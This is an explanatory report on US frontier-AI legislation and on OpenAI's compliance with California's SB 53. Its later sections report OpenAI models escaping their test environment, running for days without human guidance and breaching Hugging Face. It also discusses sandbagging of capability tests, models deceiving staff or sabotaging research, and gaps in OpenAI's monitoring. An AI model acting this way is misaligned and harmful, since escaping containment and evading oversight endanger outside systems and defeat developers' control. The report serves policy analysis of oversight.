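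The delay caused by licensing depends heavily on its design. Four permits of 60 days each would take 240 days if a developer had to obtain them one after another, and the bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet its deadline. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would grow about two and a half times in 240 days. In the December 2024 Senate bill, an initial review, a second review and an appeal could each take 90 days. Combining permits would save time, but an agency cannot speed up its reviews much without making them a formality.

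Recruiting experts is a harder problem. The Center's bill allowed faster hiring and salaries of up to 150 per cent of base pay for many posts. The December 2024 bill authorised $50 million and up to 50 staff outside the normal civil-service rules, while Chemical Facility Security News notes that the 2025 bill includes no new funding. A licensing agency would also have more to do than the EU's small evaluation unit, which does not have to approve models before release. Someone with political experience whom thezvi consulted thought the Center's bill was well drafted but that it was a serious mistake to create a new agency instead of using an existing one.

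The 80 per cent trigger would have spared officials some difficult judgements, but it had the usual weaknesses of capability tests, including sandbagging. The bill made it a misdemeanour to deliberately sabotage a score, or to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. Training one after being refused a permit was a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years. thezvi objects that this difference in penalties gives a reckless developer a reason not to apply.

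Another criticism is that testing before release misses too much. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers such testing important but insufficient and wants the government to collect reports of harm after release. His view supports making incident reporting part of a licence, and the Center's bill took an applicant's plan for such reporting into account.

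The constitutional objections may be the hardest to fix by redrafting. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. *Governing AI R&D* warns more generally that approval regulation could face challenges under the First Amendment's speech protections, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. It still considers effective regulation possible if legislators draft it carefully.

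The Center's bill invited some of these challenges with provisions meant to limit outside checks on the agency. Normally, if Congress rejects an agency's rule, the agency cannot issue substantially the same one again. The bill would have treated a rule as different if a single material threshold changed by 20 per cent. For example, after Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could have reissued it with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Neil Chilson, who later opposed SB 53, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read, and even thezvi wanted this clause removed.

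Supporters and critics disagree about which mistake is worse. Delaying several safe models for months may be justified if releasing a dangerous one could kill millions of people, but the delays and favouritism do more harm if such a disaster is very unlikely. thezvi observes that the Center's appeals process did not fit the Center's own view of the danger, because a developer could challenge a refusal before an appeal board and then in court. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments he quotes, found one check in the other direction, which let a second official contest an agency head who was not cautious enough.

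### What became of the proposals

Blumenthal hoped to turn the 2023 framework into a detailed proposal by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The bill he and Hawley introduced two years later postponed the decision on licensing, on the stated ground that regulation should be based on test evidence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Senator Blackburn's office has published a draft that reuses the bill's section headings.

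The Romney framework was never law, although AGORA lists it as enacted. In their letter, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), the senators describe it as an attempt to start a dialogue. The resulting bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), was introduced on 19 December 2024 and referred to committee, where it died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

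The Center for AI Policy's bill had no sponsors in Congress when it appeared, according to a press report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In April 2025 the group proposed a successor, which it described in *Model Legislation* (2025) as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing. After holding more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, the group ran out of money and closed. In *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee blames hasty hiring, internal disagreement and funders who prefer research to advocacy.

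Legislators have since concentrated on safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish them. According to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act of 2026 would license the outside verifiers who assess the largest developers and rely on emergency orders to stop a dangerous model.

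## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal drafts of 2026

The main federal frontier AI bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government stop a model in an emergency but, unlike some earlier proposals, would not require a licence to release one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party. FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill has three coverage tiers, while California, New York and Illinois each have two.

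### Three cumulative tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as the three states do, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill's text prints the number as "10✖26", but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives it as 10^26. A frontier developer moves into a higher tier if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

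| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; pass through a yearly outside audit; send the government summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
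| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The amounts are totals for the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. The large tier begins at an average of about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year. A laboratory that starts spending $100 million a month passes the spending test after ten months, whereas in California it would have to wait for a new calendar year. If it later cuts back, it leaves the tier slowly because old spending stays in the total for three years.

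Both totals include affiliates, defined as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, even though creating one is the simplest way to split up a business. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and a few extra words would fix it.

The federal bill's lowest tier is stricter than its counterparts in the states. New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers, but under the federal bill any frontier developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. It would also have to report the theft of a model's parameters even if the theft harmed nobody, which California does not require. The bill still requires little in the lowest tier's model reports. A report must include any assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework, but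 a developer in this tier does not need a framework.

Under the bill, a large developer would choose the risk thresholds in its own framework, as it does under SB 53, but the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A large developer would also need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model. To register, it would have to name its owners, including, for a private company, anyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a registration.

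### Three developers under the bill

Suppose three companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. The amounts below are their totals for the last 36 months, including affiliates.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $2 billion | Frontier developer |
| B | $4 billion | $12 billion | Large |
| C | $20 billion | $30 billion | Very large |

Company A spends twice the minimum for the large tier but earns too little to enter it. It reports incidents and publishes a report when it releases a model, but it needs no framework, audit or registration. If it sold another $31 million of subscriptions, it would become a large developer and normally have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

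A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to fall in the bill's large tier, so the spending test can only remove companies from that tier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, nevertheless expects the spending test to catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous costs. It says registration may finally reveal what Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, has been doing, but that could happen only if the company's revenue exceeded $50 million. The bill covers smaller companies than the state laws do mainly because its revenue threshold is so much lower.

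The spending test also exempts some companies that have full duties under state law. A bank with $50 billion in annual revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI would spend $600 million in three years, so it would be in the lowest tier even if it had trained a frontier model.

Company B spends more than the $10 billion minimum for the very large tier, but its revenue is too low to qualify. An auditor checks every year whether B has followed its own framework, while C's verifier has the harder job of judging whether C's framework is good enough. B spends an average of $4 billion a year on AI, so its models could easily be as capable as C's, and it is hard to justify treating the two companies differently on grounds of risk. A better argument is that licensed verifiers may be scarce at first. To monitor this, the bill calls for a yearly report from Congress's audit office on how many verifiers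 there are and whether they can meet demand.

### The standard for very large developers

The tier thresholds are rules, since a company can find its tier from its accounts and compute records. The verifier instead applies a standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means roughly what it does in SB 53.

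A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves to judgement. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates a one in 1,000 chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the verifier puts the chance at one in 400, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails. Verifiers cannot reliably tell those two probabilities apart with current methods.

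Unlike the British nuclear regulator's thresholds, the standard sets no upper limit on risk. If the model's benefits doubled, the developer could justify twice the risk. The bill does not require a verifier to multiply probabilities by losses, so a cautious verifier could give more weight to the worst outcomes, but another might not.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this flexibility as an advantage. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing. The bill largely takes this approach. Each licence applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods and a plan for keeping them up to date, and the Under Secretary decides whether every part of the plan is adequate.

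The developer chooses its verifier, so it has a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill's main protection against this is that a verifier can lose its licence. The rules must provide for revocation if models the verifier approved fall below the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to report problems even if its client objects. Its legal exposure is otherwise small, since people harmed by a model can sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.

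The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must send another report within a week. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident. The developer publishes a redacted version of each regular report.

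The bill is less clear about what happens if a developer fails the assessment and does nothing. It penalizes listed violations in this tier, such as denying the verifier access or missing a report, but the list does not include falling below the standard. The Under Secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, but the wording could refer to developers or to verifiers. If it refers only to verifiers, a very large developer could publish a failing assessment and carry on, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

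The assessments also might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would have a year to comply after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. The assessments could start later still if no suitable organisation applied promptly for a licence.

### Thresholds that officials can only raise

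The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would review whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

This protects companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of them, and it lets officials release ordinary developers from the law as prices rise and chips improve. But it fits badly with the same section's instructions to set thresholds that include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, and to account for more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be very dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring its developer under the law.

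The federal bill's threshold is easier to raise than the one in California's law, but just as hard to lower. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold.

### Emergency orders against any frontier developer

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue or spending. The bill defines such a risk as one that is present or impending. An order could cover part of a model's use, such as access for a particular group of customers, or apply until the developer adds a specified safeguard.

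The Secretary would give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within another 30 days. The provisional order would expire on day 45. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to replace the provisional order with a final order lasting 90 days. Renewing a final order would require a new finding based on current facts.

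A court could not review the provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a constitutional challenge. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for up to 45 days before facing an ordinary legal challenge. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

An order could also reach models that the compute threshold misses. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, including distilled models, which New York removed from its law. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so it would not automatically stop an unrelated company that had copied the model's outputs.

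The Secretary could stop Company A from using a dangerous model internally but would have limited access to information about the danger, because A would not have to register or send summaries of internal risks. Officials would probably have to rely on incident reports. The bill allows members of the public to submit these confidentially, so an employee could report a danger. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules.

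### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June. The draft covered topics from workforce training to fraud, but its section on frontier models was close to California's law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, all frontier developers had reporting duties, and those with more than $500 million in revenue also needed a framework. Unlike California's law, the draft required every developer above that figure to hire a licensed verifier.

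The July bill made the requirements stricter for some companies and easier for others. If Company B had earned its $4 billion evenly over three years, the June draft would have required it to have a licensed verifier, like Company C. Under the July bill, it needs only the compliance audit. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have had basic duties under the June draft but would need a framework and an audit under the July bill. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added emergency orders, and dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers against retaliation.

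The biggest dispute was about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but considered it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws.

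The July version covers fewer subjects, but it has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three states' existing laws as targets, although the provision refers to "new" obligations. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws.

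The bill's own duties begin above 10^26 training operations, but its limits on the states protect every AI developer, however small its models. The bill would prevent a state from requiring a safety report on a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations, and would put no federal requirement in its place.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Other proposals differ from the FRONTIER Act on who should be covered and who should be able to stop a model. The table lists each draft's position.

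| Draft | Coverage | Who checks safety | How the government could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Two tiers, divided at $500 million in revenue | Licensed verifiers, for the upper tier | Court injunctions and fines for violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Three tiers above 10^26 operations | Licensed verifiers, for the highest tier | An emergency order, with ordinary court review later |
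| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | A ban on release, which the company could challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Models above a reported 10^25 operations | Evaluators who need no licence | Action only after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The Senate draft came from talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based partly on accounts from two Senate aides. The bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state laws. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies whose models were advanced enough for the bill to cover.

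The negotiators had not published a text when Stan wrote in mid-September, and the reported description includes no number for compute or revenue. A duty of care and a capability test are both standards, so the draft would leave more to later judgement than the FRONTIER Act does. This matters little to the three companies Reuters named, which know they are at the frontier, but a fourth company approaching their level would find it much harder to tell when its duties began.

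In a letter of 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to go further. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. The FRONTIER Act meets the request for audits, and its minimum requirements for frameworks partly meet the request for government standards. Its restrictions on state law directly contradict the third request.

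Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same test but lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. This difference could matter more than the definition of risk if a model is already helping someone attack a power grid.

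Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, the Act would create a power that the government could use quickly.

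Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) asks in its headline whether 50 people could be at risk before the government could act, and reports complaints that technology firms were dictating acceptable body counts. California's legislature and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also chose 50 casualties for their definitions of catastrophic risk, so some of this criticism applies equally to their measures.

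David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had made his AI adviser, criticized the draft from the opposite side. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether 10^25 operations still marked the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

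Sacks is right that 10^25 is a low figure for a law meant only for the largest developers. Heim and Koessler's 2024 cost estimate implies that a training run of that size would have cost about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. But a compute threshold alone does not determine how heavy the burden is. A legislature could require only incident reports at 10^25 and reserve audits for companies with large budgets, much as the FRONTIER Act does above 10^26. Letting officials raise the threshold would also address Sacks's concern about the future.

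Anthropic promised revisions in response to the criticism from safety advocates. It told Stanciuc's outlet that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Hazard levels and the November proposals

A federal proposal from November would replace companies' own safety levels with a common scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define AI hazard levels. Each level would come with required safeguards. The proposal models this system on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens.

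The hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Tiers in the FRONTIER Act depend on the company's size, so all of Company C's frontier models come under the same verifier. Under the hazard scale, duties would rise with the danger of each model, so two companies with equally dangerous models would need the same safeguards.

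A common scale would make it much harder for a company to choose convenient thresholds, but its levels would be difficult to define. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. AI agencies would have to rely on capability tests and judgements about what the results mean. The proposal gives them six months to publish the whole scale and a plan to implement it. That timetable looks optimistic, since Anthropic revised its single threshold for automated research twice in 2026 and still found it hard to apply.

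Two more proposals appeared on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a rival House measure from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said in a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, that the full text would follow.

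Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The House had sent the July version of the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could change the July thresholds.

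## OpenAI's risk levels under California law

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer set its own risk levels, but requires it to follow the framework in which it publishes them. A company that breaks its own safety policy can therefore break state law. In February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by not following its Preparedness Framework, which has two risk levels, High and Critical.

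### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model, describes it as the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The model passed all three of OpenAI's tests, which covered finding and exploiting flaws, carrying out whole attacks, and working consistently. Earlier models had each fallen short on at least one. The new model succeeded in 80 per cent of the simulated attacks on networks, for example, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that level of capability. It did not regard the results as proof, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the model.

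Under the Preparedness Framework, if a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must tighten its security controls, protect against misuse before releasing the model, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards and that SB 53 had made them legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

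OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

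### What the framework's text supports

The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the framework's column describing the risk. According to that column, a model with both abilities could get around the company's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, includes protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

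Two other tables in the framework offer some support for each side. The first covers abilities that OpenAI was still researching. As a potential response to long-range autonomy, it lists a safeguards report on misalignment for any model rated High or Critical. This slightly supports OpenAI's position because it links the two conditions, but the entry might only extend the requirement to biology and self-improvement, where a High rating alone does not trigger it. The second table supports the critics' position by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI still has to write the safeguards report and can cite limited autonomy in it as evidence.

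The critics' reading is more natural, but OpenAI had a problem even under its own reading, because it admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi objects that the company rated the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of risk, but did not apply the same caution to autonomy. If it had, the model would have needed the safeguards under either reading. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

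OpenAI also concedes in the system card that its existing monitoring could not have met the requirement. The company had been checking its staff's use of such models for five months and found little sign of misalignment. But the checks did not happen in real time, so they could not stop a model from doing harm, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks.

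According to Nolan's reporting, the California Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has not publicly taken a side in the dispute. In February the office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), a July follow-up on the dispute, mentions no enforcement action.

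### Two documents with different promises

On 28 May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it treats as binding under California law. OpenAI describes it as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

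It is less clear which document had legal force between January and May, when the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute took place. The Midas Project assumed it was the Preparedness Framework. In the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI defended its reading of that document and did not argue that the law didn't apply to it. By July, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, which matches OpenAI's arrangement since May.

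| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Levels for cybersecurity | High and Critical | Three tiers, with the upper two worded much like High and Critical |
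| Misalignment safeguards at the High level or its equivalent | Required for large-scale internal deployment | No specific requirement |
| Response to the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No pledge to halt development |
| General rule on safeguards | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | They must be "appropriate" and keep the risk acceptable |

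The newer document covers smaller disasters because SB 53 does, but OpenAI promises less in it at each level. A court could decide fairly easily whether OpenAI had put a listed safeguard in place, but it would be much harder to prove that the company's safeguards were not "appropriate". The newer document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases.

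SB 53 may cover commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as well as those in its official frontier AI framework. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits. OpenAI itself states that the two documents together describe its practices. The statute, as reproduced by AGORA, also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the official framework. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which would help a developer that sincerely misread its own unclear sentence. There is no such exemption for failing to comply with the framework, so OpenAI faces more legal risk if it breaks a promise in the official framework than if it breaks one made elsewhere.

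### The July incident and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable model that it had not released.

Calvin and Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston thought the incident met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The models had operated for days without human guidance and had successfully attacked a real company. Johnston accepted that this was disputable, because one way to reach Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the July attack might not have involved the most serious kind. The other way, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, has no such condition, but someone still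 has to decide how new the attack was and how well defended the target was.

OpenAI had pledged that at the Critical level it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It gave no separate rating for the unreleased model.

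In the same announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model not involved in the breach. The company paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. By 18 August, OpenAI had also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, but some Astra training met the new requirements and could go ahead.

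This was a substantial slowdown but not a complete halt. OpenAI could reply that it no longer needed to halt, because the pledge lasts only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards. Under a literal reading, a developer could satisfy the pledge by writing down a list of controls. The framework never defined a Critical standard, so a court enforcing the pledge would have had to decide for itself whether OpenAI's new controls were good enough.

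Johnston also raised the argument from February again. Models that operated alone for days seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked, and he asked where the misalignment safeguards were. On OpenAI's own reading, a model with both abilities needs these safeguards if the company uses it internally on a large scale. By then, however, the requirement was in the document that OpenAI treats as voluntary.

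OpenAI did strengthen its monitoring after the breach. It disclosed that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false.

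OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, released a 91-page analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's account describes earlier signs of models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, which the company had missed or failed to act on. The outside analysis therefore did not cover most of the period when OpenAI might have prevented the breach.

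Six days later, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating. OpenAI had said in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, but two weeks before the rating, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewrite was still under way. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a training run. The company was still working on a framework to codify them.

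SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to tell the state about the breach, but the statute is not clear on this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law also covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so it may not apply to OpenAI's test, which measured hacking ability. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

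### How a developer can change its levels

SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the rule sets no standard that the justification must meet, though the rule against misleading statements still applies.

The deadline could also allow a company to weaken its framework just before releasing a model and publish the change afterwards. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard at its second level, and a new model reaches that level on 1 March. The company could drop the requirement on 2 March, release the model on 3 March and publish the new framework on 1 April. A court might hold that the company had to follow the old version until it published the new one, but the statute does not expressly require this. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the 30-day deadline and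 adds that a committee of the board will see material changes.

Reinterpreting a risk level can be easier than amending it. OpenAI's explanation in February changed which models needed misalignment safeguards, if its critics read the old text correctly. OpenAI presented the explanation as a clarification, which does not trigger the 30-day rule. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections. OpenAI would have to announce this, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. A company that uses a clause like this is following its framework, so the state has nothing to enforce.

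Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the unilateral commitment to pause. But Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its SB 53 document and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary. The 30-day rule therefore applied to the pause commitment only if the compliance framework also contained that commitment. Even then, Anthropic could have lawfully removed it by publishing a new version of the framework and giving its reasons.

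SB 53 probably did not cause that change, since Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally would apply without any statute. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

### Whether enforcement weakens the promises

thezvi supports holding OpenAI to its framework but complains that the law punishes the company for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the Midas Project would have had much less to cite. A developer's lawyers can see this as well as anyone.

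Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal commitments in a separate document, which is the best evidence that developers respond to this incentive. Anthropic announced the split just before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its legal document less than four months after the Codex dispute. A more generous explanation is that the split lets a company keep ambitious voluntary promises that its lawyers would not allow in a binding document. That is better than deleting them, but it leaves the most ambitious promises about as hard to enforce as they were before the law.

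Fines are probably too small to give OpenAI much reason either to comply or to weaken its framework. thezvi would not delay a release by even a day to avoid the few million dollars OpenAI might owe. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. For a company that spends $100 million running those models, monitoring would cost $20 million, twenty times the maximum penalty for a single violation.

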